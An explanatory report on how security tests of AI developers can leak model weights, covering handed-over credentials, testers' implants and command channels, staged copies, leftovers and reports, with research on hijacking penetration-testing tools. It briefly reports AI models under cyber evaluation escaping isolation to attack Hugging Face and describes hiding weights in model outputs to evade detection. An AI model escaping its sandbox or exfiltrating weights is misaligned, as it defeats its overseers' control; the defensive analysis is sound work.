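# How security tests of AI developers can expose the model weights they are meant to protect

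## Model weights and how their protection is tested

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by using billions of these numbers to process its input. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting them until the output is useful. The weights are stored as ordinary data. For the most advanced ("frontier") models, they take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how AI developers could protect weights from theft.

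Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, as well as the data gathering and research behind the model. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. These figures are old and training costs were already rising fast, so theft probably saves more now.

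A copy of the weights computes exactly what the original does, without the owner's supervision. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's first author, explains that a developer can monitor only the copy it runs itself. A thief can also train the model a little further to remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

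Theft of this kind leaves the developer's own copy working as before, so the only signs are traces of the copying, such as log entries or unexplained traffic. The size of the weights helps the defender because a terabyte is hard to overlook when it leaves all at once, which takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Spread over thirty days, the same transfer needs only about three megabits per second, roughly the load of one video stream. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025; exfiltration means moving data out of the organisation's control) contrasts the defender's advantage of size with the attacker's main advantage, that users expect to send a model enormous numbers of requests every day.

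An attacker who controls the server that answers those requests can hide pieces of the weights in the answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes how the compromised server encodes the hidden data in its choices among plausible next words. Small numerical variations make uncompromised servers differ slightly in these choices too, so a patient attacker can stay within the normal range and avoid detection unless the defender combines weak evidence from many responses. Both papers cover leaks through the model's output. The 2025 paper deliberately excludes simpler routes, such as an upload through a developer's laptop, but a security test is more likely to open one of those.

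The better evidence on how long an intruder can go undetected comes from outside AI. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group that analysts link to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a routine software update. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the attackers then planted malware in more than 200 of them. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo cites an estimate that the attackers had undetected access for about 14 months. They took emails and documents, not model weights, but Nevo considers machine-learning infrastructure less secure than other software, partly because the industry has built it in a hurry.

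A developer has no way to make stolen weights stop working, whereas it can change a stolen password. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Newer models reduce the commercial value of an old copy, but Nevo argues that they reduce the risk of misuse much less, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

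*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 5, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting weights. That may be enough against criminals but is too little against a capable state. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account of the same story. However, Anthropic's own August risk report concedes that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. Outside assessments will always be open to objections like Anthropic's, so somebody has to try to reach the weights to find out whether an intruder could.

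### Penetration tests and red teams

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into systems to find as many weaknesses as possible. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how testers often launch real attacks on real systems and data, with the tools that attackers commonly use. Most penetration tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. Testers also exploit weaknesses to confirm that they exist, whereas automated scanners only report possible ones.

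A red team is a group authorised to act as a realistic attacker, often without the defenders' knowledge. According to NIST's glossary, its purpose is to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. It does not aim to find every weakness, and Scarfone and colleagues note that testers in covert tests normally get in through the most basic flaws and leave many others undiscovered. Covert tests also cost more and carry more risk than tests that the IT staff know about, but they give a truer picture of everyday security because nobody is on special alert.

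The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out in detail the roles in security tests of banks and other financial firms, and the same roles apply easily enough to tests of AI developers. The testers carry out the simulated attack. The defenders, or blue team, are all the staff and suppliers who do not know about the test. The control team is the few people at the tested organisation who know about the test, supervise it and can stop it. The ECB wants some of them to be at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents, so that nobody calls the police over a simulated attack.

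Before a test starts, the developer and the testers agree in writing on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, how and when they may do so, and what they must do with what they find. According to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, these rules give the testers authority to carry out the agreed activities without further permission. The wording matters because, if the rules allow testers to copy files from a certain server, nobody has to approve each copy.

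### The stages of a test

Guides divide the work differently, but a full exercise has six stages. The first is scoping, when the control team decides which systems the test covers and what the testers must achieve. The ECB calls these objectives "flags" and asks for at least one per system. For an AI developer, a flag might be the ability to read the storage that holds the weights. This preparation can take six months under the ECB's scheme.

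Testers then gather information about the organisation's people and machines, and try to get in by tricking an employee, exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server, or planting a device on the premises. Their time is limited, while a real attacker's might not be, so when they get stuck the control team may give them what the ECB calls a "leg-up", such as an account or a connection to the internal network. A leg-up saves weeks of work, but it also gives testers real access for the exercise, and the ECB requires a record of it.

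From the first machine, the testers move through the network, using each new password or privilege to reach more systems. Scarfone and colleagues describe this as a loop in which every successful attack leads to more discovery and then to another attack. Along the way, testers may install an implant, which is software that keeps their access open, and run a command channel, the connection through which they send the implant commands and receive results. An attacker would need the same tools to steal the weights.

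Testers reach the target when they capture the flag and keep evidence that they did. The ECB requires at least one scenario that aims at the confidentiality of information, and at least twelve weeks for the whole active attack.

After the test, the testers have four weeks to report how they got in, and the defenders write a matching report on what they noticed. The two sides then replay the attack together. A good report could also show a real attacker how to get in. The ECB treats both reports as highly sensitive and wants the organisation to control who sees them, how long they are kept and when they are destroyed.

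In the last step, clean-up, the testers shut down command channels, remove implants, delete or change the passwords and keys they captured, and dispose of the data they collected. Anything they miss, such as an account, a credential, a file or a changed setting, is a leftover. In its instructions, the ECB prefers that clean-up wait until after the replay and allows up to ten weeks for the reports and joint exercises, so the testers' equipment may stay in place for weeks after the attack ends, even in a test that follows the instructions. The ECB also warns that a backup taken during the test may contain the testers' tools, and restoring it later would bring them back.

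Scarfone and colleagues write that penetration testing poses a high risk to an organisation's networks and systems, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never eliminate it. They are mainly concerned with damage and outages. The ECB also warns of data loss or disclosure, the danger that matters most for weights.

### Three activities that people confuse

AI developers use much the same words for three quite different kinds of work.

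Testing a developer's defences means attacking the organisation itself, including its networks, offices and staff. It is the subject here.

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can hack. The evaluators give the model practice targets, normally inside a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program or AI agent from reaching anything else. The developer's own network is not supposed to be a target.

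Prompting a model to misbehave means writing requests that might get it to break its own rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. AI companies usually call this "red teaming" too. It may require only a chat window, and it has little to do with the theft of model weights.

Cyber evaluations are relevant to weight theft because they put attack tools and attacking agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) on or near a developer's systems. The isolation around these tests can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the incident.

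### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff may run the test. They know the systems, and their findings can stay within the company. But they also know what the defenders can detect, which makes the exercise less realistic, and the ECB accepts internal testers only in exceptional circumstances. Contractors from security firms are the usual alternative, and RAND recommends outside red teams for AI developers too. Contractors bring a fresh perspective, but they also work for other clients and may keep notes and tools on machines the developer does not control.

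Independent evaluators are organisations that examine AI models or a developer's safety claims, sometimes with more access than any customer gets. Government teams come from security agencies or state AI institutes and may have classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate. AI agents are the newest testers and can carry out some or all of an attack themselves. Bribery is not a risk with agents, but they can misread the limits of their assignment, and they work faster than a control team can follow.

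Each tester with access to the weights is another person or program that could leak them. Nevo, talking to Rodriguez and Harris, imagines a chief executive who has 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each will not leak them. The chance that none of them leaks is about 36%. Adding five equally trustworthy testers with full access would lower it to about 33%. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently and that testers get full access, though a sensible developer would give them much less. RAND points out that most people who work with weights do not need to be able to read the whole file, and testers hardly need it more than they do.

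Testing can help a developer close holes that already existed and that a thief may have been looking for. But the developer gains only if somebody repairs what the testers found, whereas the added exposure begins as soon as the testers have access and lasts until the last credential, copy and report is gone or secured. A test can therefore add more exposure than it removes. An organisation can tolerate a small mistake in that balance with most data, but not with weights, because one complete copy in the wrong hands is enough to compromise them.

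Nobody has publicly reported the loss of frontier weights through an authorised test, so the evidence is indirect. Analysis can trace how a test might open a path to the weights, and experiments and measurements can show how often some of the steps along that path succeed. Incident reports can prove that a particular failure happens, though most involve data other than weights. Written rules show what organisations require of their testers, but they are weaker evidence of what the testers do.

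## Six ways a test can open a path to the weights

Suppose a developer hires five outside testers to find out whether an intruder could copy its newest model from its training cluster, the thousands of linked processors used to train it. The weights take up two terabytes and are encrypted in storage. The testers' flag, or target, is permission to read them. Preparing the testers takes the first two weeks, and they attack from week 3 to week 14. Reports and joint exercises follow until week 24, when the testers clean up. The example is invented, but the lengths of the attack and follow-up fit the ECB's rules.

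A security test can expose the weights themselves or a route to them, such as a password, a map of the network or a description of a flaw. Someone who gets a route still has to use it without being stopped. The developer may close the route first, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights.

### What the developer hands over

In week 1 the developer gives the testers two employee accounts, a diagram of the network and the code of the service that controls access to the weights. Its engineers also spend an afternoon explaining how the cluster works. RAND recommends much the same for its third security level, where an elite outside team gets the design, the code, employee credentials and almost any other access that would let it test another part of the system.

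A dishonest tester could sell anything gained from the test, including account credentials and the network diagram, and a thief could steal it from a tester's laptop or mailbox. RAND lists outside auditors among the people whose privileged access could give an attacker a starting point inside the network. Testers remember what they learned after the test ends, the accounts work until somebody disables them, and the diagram stays useful until the developer rearranges the network, which may not happen for years.

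All of this is only a route to the weights as long as the two accounts cannot read them. RAND would limit the ability to copy weights to 20 people, and the testers do not need to be among them. But an engineer who explains in the briefing why the company built the cluster as it did may reveal how it trains its models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. The testers should therefore hear only about the systems they are going to attack.

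Testers' accounts are easier to control than their knowledge. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes security checklists, recommends monitoring these accounts and removing them or returning them to normal after the test. Its check, *Control and Monitor Accounts Associated With Penetration Testing*, starts from two lists of accounts, one compiled before the test and one after. In the invented engagement, the developer could also set the accounts to expire at the end of week 14 and restrict them to laptops it owns.

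### The testers' command channel

In week 5 a tester tricks an engineer into opening a document that installs an implant on the engineer's workstation. The implant connects to a relay, a rented server that passes on the testers' commands and hides where they come from. Anyone who breaks into the relay can also send commands to the implant. If the connection is unencrypted and the implant accepts commands from anyone, an attacker on the network between the implant and the relay may be able to send them without breaking into the relay.

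Wesley McGrew, who directed testing at the US firm HORNE Cyber, had already demonstrated weaknesses of this kind in common testing tools when he proposed remedies in 2017. His paper *Protecting Penetration Tests* describes a poorly trained tester as a vulnerable extension of the client's network. Encrypting the channel solves only part of the problem, because an attacker who can watch the testers break into a machine can usually repeat what they did.

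The danger grows as the testers gain access. In week 5 the channel leads to one workstation. By week 10 the testers have reached an account that backs up the weights and can read them, so an outsider who controls the channel can also read them. The exposure lasts until the last implant stops responding. In this engagement, the testers do not start removing implants until week 24, ten weeks after the attack ends.

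The developer could close most of this path by hosting the relay itself and requiring implants that accept commands only from the testers and delete themselves on a fixed date. McGrew recommends sending traffic from weak tools through an encrypted tunnel. If the testers cannot secure a channel across the internet, he would have them show that they can get in, then leave further exploration to the part of the test that starts inside the network. These precautions make the test less realistic. For example, if the relay is inside the developer's network, the defenders have no chance to notice a connection to an unfamiliar outside server.

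### Copies that the testers gather

Of everything the testers do, a staging test exposes the weights most directly. Staging means gathering data in one place before moving it out, as attackers often do. In week 10, to see whether anyone would notice, a tester copies the weights from the protected store into a temporary folder. The copy is unencrypted, and 400 researchers have accounts that can open the folder. Any of them could now take the weights, and so could an intruder who had been in the cluster for months without getting into the protected store.

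If a tester copies the weights to a folder and deletes it the next morning, the cluster's nightly backup may already have copied it, and the developer may keep that backup for 90 days. RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, including temporary ones that everybody has forgotten. One of its examples is Uber, where attackers exploited backups of user data in a less secure environment.

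Taking only a sample of the weights may not be safe either. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight, because models still work reasonably well at that precision. It also warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If the invented model uses 16 bits per weight, a quarter of its weights stored at four bits each would take up 125 gigabytes, which is about 6% of the original file and fits on a memory stick.

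The key that decrypts the weights is smaller still. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, short enough for a tester to write on a piece of paper. A thief who has the key also needs the encrypted file. The developer can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but the old key will still decrypt any copy that somebody has already taken.

The rules of engagement should therefore forbid testers to copy weights or keys and require them to stop once they have read access. Testers can prove access in other ways, and they can check whether the alarms work by moving a decoy file of random numbers the same size as the weights. RAND already recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every full copy of the weights, and the developer has no reason to exempt testers.

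A hardware limit on outgoing data protects the weights even if a tester ignores the rules. For its fourth security level, RAND suggests limiting the servers that hold the weights to sending out perhaps 5% of the weights' size in a year. At that rate, even the 125-gigabyte portion would take 15 months to send. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply. Some considered such limits very useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work.

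### Real alarms during a test

One night in week 11, an alarm shows that a backup server is sending a lot of data to an unfamiliar address. The analyst on duty reports it to the head of security operations, who belongs to the control team and knows that the testers reached that server the week before, so the head tells the analyst to leave it alone. But the testers have gone home, and the data is going to somebody else. At 500 megabits per second, two terabytes take about nine hours to transfer.

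A thief can benefit from the test without knowing about it, although one who does know can time the theft to coincide with it. The head of security's mistake is understandable, because if 19 out of 20 alarms in those weeks come from the testers, blaming the testers is right 95% of the time. McGrew reports that clients tend to pass on suspicious activity with the words "this is probably your team, but…", and that some of it came from real attackers, though he does not say how much. The risk can also outlast the attack phase, because defenders who find a strange implant in week 20 may assume that the testers left it there.

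Keeping the test secret from most of the defenders helps, since they then treat every alarm as real. The few people on the control team must then decide whether an alarm came from the test or a real attack, and they need evidence to do so. The testers can log the time and machine for every action, and the control team can treat an alarm as real unless the testers match it to a log entry within a few minutes. McGrew suggests that the two sides exchange mobile numbers so they can still reach each other if a network fails.

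The closest known case at an AI developer comes from the cyber evaluations OpenAI ran in the weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the AI agents under evaluation. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that OpenAI took an internal service offline and revoked credentials only after the service failed on July 4. The staff had correctly identified the test but underestimated what it was doing. A control team therefore has to ask whether the testers caused an alarm and, if so, whether the rules of engagement allowed what they did.

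### What stays behind

By week 24 the testers have put implants on six machines, created an administrator account in a hurry and switched off a check that lets only approved software run on the cluster. It is normal for testers to leave this much behind. Manning's *Post-engagement cleanup*, a chapter of a textbook for testers, assumes that a penetration test with no attempt at stealth leaves accounts, backdoors, files and changed settings throughout the client's network.

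One of the six machines is away for repair during the clean-up. When it comes back in week 27, its implant starts trying to connect to the relay server again. The testers no longer rent that server, so its address may belong to another customer of the same hosting company. That customer can take control of the implant unless the implant verifies the identity of the server it connects to.

McGrew's teams have found implants from other firms' earlier tests still running on clients' systems. They have also broken in through accounts that they later learned previous testers had created. He does not say how often this happened, and his clients were not AI developers, but it shows that a stranger can find and use what testers leave behind. In the invented engagement, the forgotten implant is a route to the weights. A forgotten account that could read the weights would expose them directly until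 somebody noticed it, possibly for years.

Testers are more likely to remove everything if they write down each change as they make it. McGrew adds that they cannot always delete the accounts they created, so the client's staff sometimes have to do it. The developer should also do its own check, because testers look in the places they remember. Comparing the accounts that existed before and after the test would reveal the extra administrator. RAND recommends frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a secured reference copy, which should also catch the disabled check.

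### Reports and proof kept elsewhere

In week 18, the testers deliver their report, a step-by-step account of how they reached the weights. It comes with proof-of-access artifacts, which testers keep to show that they reached a target. These can be screenshots, passwords or samples of the data. One screenshot shows a password that still works. Copies of the report and artifacts are soon on the testing firm's file server, on two laptops and in the developer's email.

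A thief who breaks into any of these places gets a route that testers have already shown to work. McGrew describes testers' accumulated scan results, notes and reports as a "roadmap" for attackers, and says that reports often contain more sensitive information than the client should entrust to any one employee. Testers sometimes learn habits that make this worse. According to Packt's *Cleaning up any trails left behind*, from another textbook, testers should move their evidence from the client's machines to their command server for safekeeping. This leaves the client's machines clean but puts the evidence on the server that an attacker would already most want to take over.

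How long the report stays dangerous depends mainly on how quickly the developer fixes the problems it describes. Once the developer has repaired a flaw and changed the passwords, instructions for exploiting them are much less useful to an attacker, though details of the network's design stay useful for longer. If the report contains a sample of the weights, repairs don't reduce the harm from exposing that sample.

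The testers' notes are dangerous even before there is a report. In the invented engagement, the testers find a serious flaw in week 6 and do not mention it until week 18. For those 12 weeks, their notes describe an unfixed flaw that the defenders do not know about. McGrew says testers usually hold back their findings because the client's staff would otherwise close each route before the testers could see where it led. He makes an exception for flaws that an outside attacker could exploit at any time, and says testers should report those soon after finding them.

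The developer can limit this path by having the testers write and store their report on the developer's systems, and by changing every password and key the report contains. Both sides should agree before the test on what the testers will delete and when.

### When a test is worth the risk

Let *p*₀ be the chance that somebody steals the weights in the coming year if there is no test. Let *p*₁ be that chance after a test and the repairs that follow it, and let *q* be the chance that the test itself leads to a theft. The test pays if

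*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *q*.

Take purely hypothetical figures of 5% for *p*₀, 4% for *p*₁ and 0.1% for *q*. The test removes one percentage point of risk and adds a tenth of a point, so the developer comes out 0.9 points ahead. (Strictly, the combined chance after the test is 4.096% and not 4.1%, because both kinds of theft could happen in the same year. With numbers this small it makes no difference.)

If the developer repairs nothing, *p*₁ stays at 5% and the test has only added risk. With these figures, repairs offset that added risk once they achieve a tenth of the possible reduction in *p*₁.

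Keeping old test reports adds risk when repairs are incomplete. Suppose the developer makes half of the improvement, which lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the testing firm keeps the full report. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody steals the report, and a 30% chance that the thief can use one of the remaining flaws to get the weights, the report adds 0.6 points of risk a year. Together with the original 0.1 points, this exceeds the reduction from the repairs. If the firm deletes its copy after a month, the report adds only about 0.05 points, and the test reduces overall risk again.

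| After the test | Risk removed by repairs | Risk added by the test | Change in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repairs made, report deleted promptly | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 lower |
| No repairs, even if nobody steals the report | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 higher |
| Half the improvement, report kept all year | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 higher |
| Half the improvement, report deleted after a month | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 lower |

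*Hypothetical figures, in percentage points.*

In the third case, the test keeps doing harm after the first year. The brief exposure during the attack is over, but the report still adds 0.6 points a year while the repairs remove only 0.5. This continues until the developer makes the remaining repairs or the firm deletes the report.

Nobody knows how often testers leave an implant behind or how often a thief finds one. Working through an invented engagement can show that a path exists and what would close it, but not how often either happens. McGrew describes what his teams saw without saying how many tests they ran. RAND listed an attack if there was evidence that it had worked somewhere or if enough experts vouched for it, so readers can learn little from the list about how common an attack is. The lack of public cases doesn't show that such attacks are rare, since many of the national security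 experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

A developer can still use the inequality to work out what to ask before it signs a contract. A developer with no staff free to make repairs in the next few months should probably postpone the test.

### How realistic the test should be

The best argument for realistic tests is that defences can fail for years without anybody noticing. Many secret government networks are meant to be disconnected from the internet, and their operators run automated tests to check. One expert told RAND that unintended connections happened about 300 times a year on such networks. These are among the most carefully guarded systems, so an AI developer that has never tried to get data out of its own cluster has little reason to think it does better. RAND also cites its earlier research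 on software flaws that exploit developers had found and kept to themselves. It typically took about five years for anyone else to learn of them.

Real attackers also ignore the limits that testers accept. If the rules exclude the backup servers as too sensitive, the test won't show whether they are secure, and a thief may well start there. McGrew wants testers to be much more careful, but still thinks a test is more likely to find the flaws that matter if it resembles a real attack.

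The argument for restraint is that one stolen copy of the weights is a total loss. That is a good reason to take *q* seriously, but not to refuse to test, because a thief who gets in without help from a test causes the same loss. A developer that cares only about keeping the weights should want any test that lowers the total chance of theft.

Restraint makes more sense as an argument about how to test. Suppose the developer could have testers attack a replica of the cluster that contains random numbers instead of the weights. Because the replica would not match the original perfectly, the test might lower the risk to 4.2% instead of 4%, but the test itself might add only 0.01 percentage points of risk. This would reduce the risk by a net 0.79 points, compared with 0.9 for the realistic test. If the realistic test added 0.3 points instead of 0.1, its net reduction would be only 0.7 points.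 It would still lower the risk overall, but the replica would be the better choice.

RAND's recommendations combine the two approaches. RAND wants outside testers to have generous access to nearly everything around the weights. But at its fourth level, it would never allow third parties access to the weights or to the protected systems that hold them. At that level, it also wants a team to start from those systems and look for ways to get information out. RAND does not say that the information has to be the weights, or that outsiders have to do this test.

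This division of labour seems right to me, and it sacrifices less realism than one might expect. By the time the testers have permission to read the weights, they have already shown that the defences failed. Copying the real file would only let them also test whether anybody notices it leaving, and they can mostly test that with a decoy of the same size and format in the same storage. The decoy may miss a fault that affects only the real file, such as a monitoring rule that someone attached to the wrong folder, but the developer's own staff can check for that without giving an outsider a copy.

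## Experiments and measurements on testers' own security

Wesley McGrew spent several years attacking penetration testers' equipment before he proposed ways to protect it. In talks at the hacker conferences DEF CON and Black Hat, starting in 2013, he showed how an outsider could take over devices and programs that testers commonly use. Security companies later searched the open internet for similar weaknesses. None of this work involved model weights or AI developers, but the testers that AI developers hire use the same tools and often work for the same firms.

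### Attacks on testers' tools

McGrew's first target was the Pwn Plug, a small computer that a tester hides in a client's office and operates from elsewhere. An outsider could run commands on it remotely by exploiting flaws in the tester's control interface. Anyone who found the device in the office could also tamper with it directly. Because testers reuse the device, an attack could affect more than one client. *Pwn the Pwn Plug*, InfoconDB's archived abstract of the 2013 talk, raises the possibility that an attacker who controls a tester's device could quietly collect information from several tests.

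In 2015 he showed that someone within radio range could take control of the WiFi Pineapple, a popular device for testing wireless networks. He also examined some of the testing tools included in the Kali Linux operating system and found that many did not protect commands or client data by default. According to InfoconDB's *I Hunt Penetration Testers* (2015), he expected attackers to take an interest because the average tester knows little about the weaknesses of these tools, while the information testers gather from their clients is very valuable.

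The result most directly relevant to weights came a year later, when McGrew's *Secure Penetration Testing Operations* presented a program that takes over a Meterpreter session already in progress. Meterpreter is the implant used by Metasploit, a free platform for breaking into systems, and most testers' training covers it. Whoever runs the program gets the tester's control of the machine, and can usually hand the session back afterwards to the tester, who carries on as before. Many sessions were encrypted to get past security software, but in the usual configuration the implant did not check whose server was answering it.

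Hijacking the testers' session can be more useful to an attacker than knowing how they got in. If the testers tricked an engineer into opening a document, an attacker who watched them do it would still have to trick someone. Taking over the session gives the attacker immediate access to the engineer's machine and anything the testers have reached from it.

The experiment shows that this could happen if the attacker can intercept and change the traffic between the testers and the implant. That is demanding, and a foreign intelligence service is much more likely to manage it than an ordinary criminal. An experiment can't show how often anyone does this, but McGrew heard from people who had exploited weaknesses in testers' tools. Most of them were defenders in red team exercises who had bent the rules of engagement to get back at the testers.

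### What has been fixed

Metasploit's developers knew about the hijacking problem before the talk. In June 2015 they added a "paranoid mode", in which the implant connects only to a server whose identity it can verify. Few testers seem to have noticed. When McGrew searched the web for the feature in March 2016, he got fewer than 400 results, and most were unrelated or repeated the developers' own description.

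Rapid7 (2020), the company behind Metasploit, announced that all Meterpreter traffic would be encrypted from version 6 onwards. According to Metasploit's release notes, the aim is to be "secure by default", and the encryption covers both the commands testers send and the files they transfer. This should stop an eavesdropper from reading a client's data in transit. It may not stop someone from impersonating the server, because encryption alone does not verify the server's identity. Metasploit's documentation still lists paranoid mode, which adds that check, as a separate topic, so testers probably still have to switch it on. A developer should therefore ask whether the implant verifies the server, not only whether its traffic is encrypted.

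The tool is still in active development. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released*, from July 2026, announces 422 new modules in two years and a feature for changing how the implant's web traffic looks. New code can introduce new flaws, so a fix from 2020 doesn't guarantee that the version testers use today is secure.

Another researcher, Justin Steven, found flaws in Metasploit that let someone who controlled a machine the testers had broken into write files to the testers' own computer, and possibly take it over. An intruder already on one of the developer's less important machines could have used these flaws to follow the testers to better-protected ones. Rapid7 fixed the flaws and recommended paranoid mode. McGrew says the WiFi Pineapple's security has also improved a good deal since 2015.

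The fixes are some reassurance that the flaws were real, which matters because McGrew worked for a firm that sold penetration tests and so had a commercial interest. In *Protecting Pentests*, McGrew (2017) suggests that testers explain their precautions to clients and encourage them to ask whether previous firms took as much care. This advice is sound, but following it can also help a firm win business from competitors.

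### What testers learn

McGrew thought that much of the problem came from training. Even if a tool can run securely, testers who have only seen it run insecurely may not know how to do so. For his 2016 talk, he reviewed 23 works that teach penetration testing: 16 books, four standards or guidance documents, and the public material from three courses. He checked which of seven safety topics each work mentioned, and whether it taught at least one unsafe practice without explaining the danger.

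Fourteen of the 23 works mentioned none of the seven topics, and only four mentioned more than two.

| Topic | Works that mentioned it, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Protecting client data in storage | 8 |
| Protecting client data on its way to the testers | 6 |
| Keeping the client's systems secure during the test | 4 |
| Securing the testers' own computers | 3 |
| Communicating securely with the client | 3 |
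| Researching the client online without giving the test away | 2 |
| Working over networks where others may be listening | 1 |

*Totals from the chart of results in McGrew's 2016 paper.*

Twenty works taught something unsafe without a warning, most often insecure use of implants. McGrew also found books that recommended sending captured password hashes (scrambled passwords) to public websites that try to crack them. Others taught readers to leave a way into the client's machine that anyone could use without a password. Only one work, Thomas Wilhelm's *Professional Penetration Testing*, mentioned all seven topics and explained the risks of what it taught.

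McGrew counted a topic as mentioned even if a 500-page book gave it only one paragraph. One of the works was a fraudulent e-book that contained only terminology and no instruction, and his chart implies that even this one mentioned at least two of the topics. However, he read the most promising chapters and then spent only a few seconds on each remaining page, so he may have missed some passages. He worked alone and did not name the other books, which makes his scoring hard to check.

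The review is also ten years old. Many of the books came out before paranoid mode existed, as McGrew acknowledges, and today's books may well be better. A review of books can only show what testers were reading. McGrew does report that his teams saw the same habits on real engagements, but he doesn't say how many.

His best field evidence is the implants left over from earlier tests that his teams found on clients' networks. These were live Meterpreter shells, the same kind of implant that McGrew had learned to hijack. He does not say whether anyone else had used them. He advises telling the client soon after finding one rather than waiting for the final report.

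These discoveries don't show how often testers leave things behind, because there is no count of the networks that his teams searched and found clean. An AI developer could start collecting that figure with little extra work by asking each new team to look for anything the last one left, and recording the result even when the team finds nothing. One developer would have too few tests to learn much, but several could pool their results.

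### Advice on client data

McGrew's 2017 paper gives more guidance on protecting client data than the books he reviewed. He wants testers to encrypt the data as it leaves the client's network and in storage. If they cannot encrypt the connection, he wants them to consider how sensitive the data is before taking any. He also advises moving collected data off hidden devices, laptops and phones as soon as possible, so that a thief who gets into one finds little.

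After the test, the firm may keep its report and any general notes about flaws and tools that aren't specific to the client's network. It should securely delete the rest. If it keeps network details for the client's test next year, it should encrypt them between tests. The firm should explain these practices to clients before they sign, because some have their own retention rules.

Most of this advice suits an AI developer well, except that McGrew tells testers to move the data to their own team's storage. That is sensible for a firm choosing between a laptop and a guarded server, but an AI developer should keep anything that could lead to the weights on its own systems.

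McGrew also asks testers to check their own logs for signs of an intruder after each engagement and to review every exception they made to their safety procedures. Between engagements, they can attack their own set-up in a laboratory. He accepts that this care takes extra time. If a developer pushes for a shorter engagement, the testers may not have time to review their logs.

### Practice targets left online

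Security staff often practise on training applications, which are websites deliberately built with well-known security holes. Companies also use them to demonstrate security products. They are harmless on an isolated machine, but attackers can break into them very easily if they run anywhere else.

Pentera's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) began when a Pentera researcher doing a security assessment came across one of these applications in a client's live cloud environment, where it gave access to credentials with administrator rights. To find out how common this was, the researcher picked ten widely used applications, worked out how to recognise each one, and searched for them with Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices. The search returned more than 10,000 results. After removing duplicates, dead links and decoys set up by other researchers, Pentera was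 left with 1,926 live applications on 1,626 servers.

Of those servers, 974 ran on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Pentera used an automated tool to break into applications on these servers and collect any credentials it found. It left the other 652 servers alone. A machine in the cloud usually has its own identity, and a program running on it can ask the cloud platform for temporary credentials for that identity. Those credentials carry the permissions that somebody gave the machine, perhaps in a hurry for a demonstration that ended months ago.

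Pentera obtained 109 distinct sets of credentials in this way. Many gave far more access than a training application needs, though Pentera does not say how many. Some let the holder read and write stored files, open the vaults where companies keep passwords and keys, or create and destroy machines. Some gave administrator rights over the entire account. In several cases Pentera also found working access tokens for other services, private source code and real users' data.

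Three of the exposed applications belonged to companies that sell security. One at Cloudflare gave read access to hundreds of storage buckets, the containers where cloud platforms keep files, and one at F5 gave access to several more. One at Palo Alto Networks gave full control of a cloud account, which the company described as an isolated training account with nothing sensitive in it. All three companies confirmed the problem and fixed it. Pentera says it did not open any of Cloudflare's buckets.

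If an AI developer stores its weights in the cloud, an attacker with read access to the bucket that holds them could steal them, unless the weights are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. AI developers also have their own reason to run vulnerable applications, because cyber evaluations need something for the model to attack. These targets belong in a separate cloud account that has no permissions in any other.

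Pentera looked most closely at DVWA, a training application, and found that attackers had already left traces on about 20% of the 616 copies in its results. The attackers had installed software that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, and had left themselves ways to return. One script reinstalled itself if anyone deleted it, and removed rival attackers' software. Getting in took little skill, since 334 of the 616 copies still accepted the username "admin" and the password "password".

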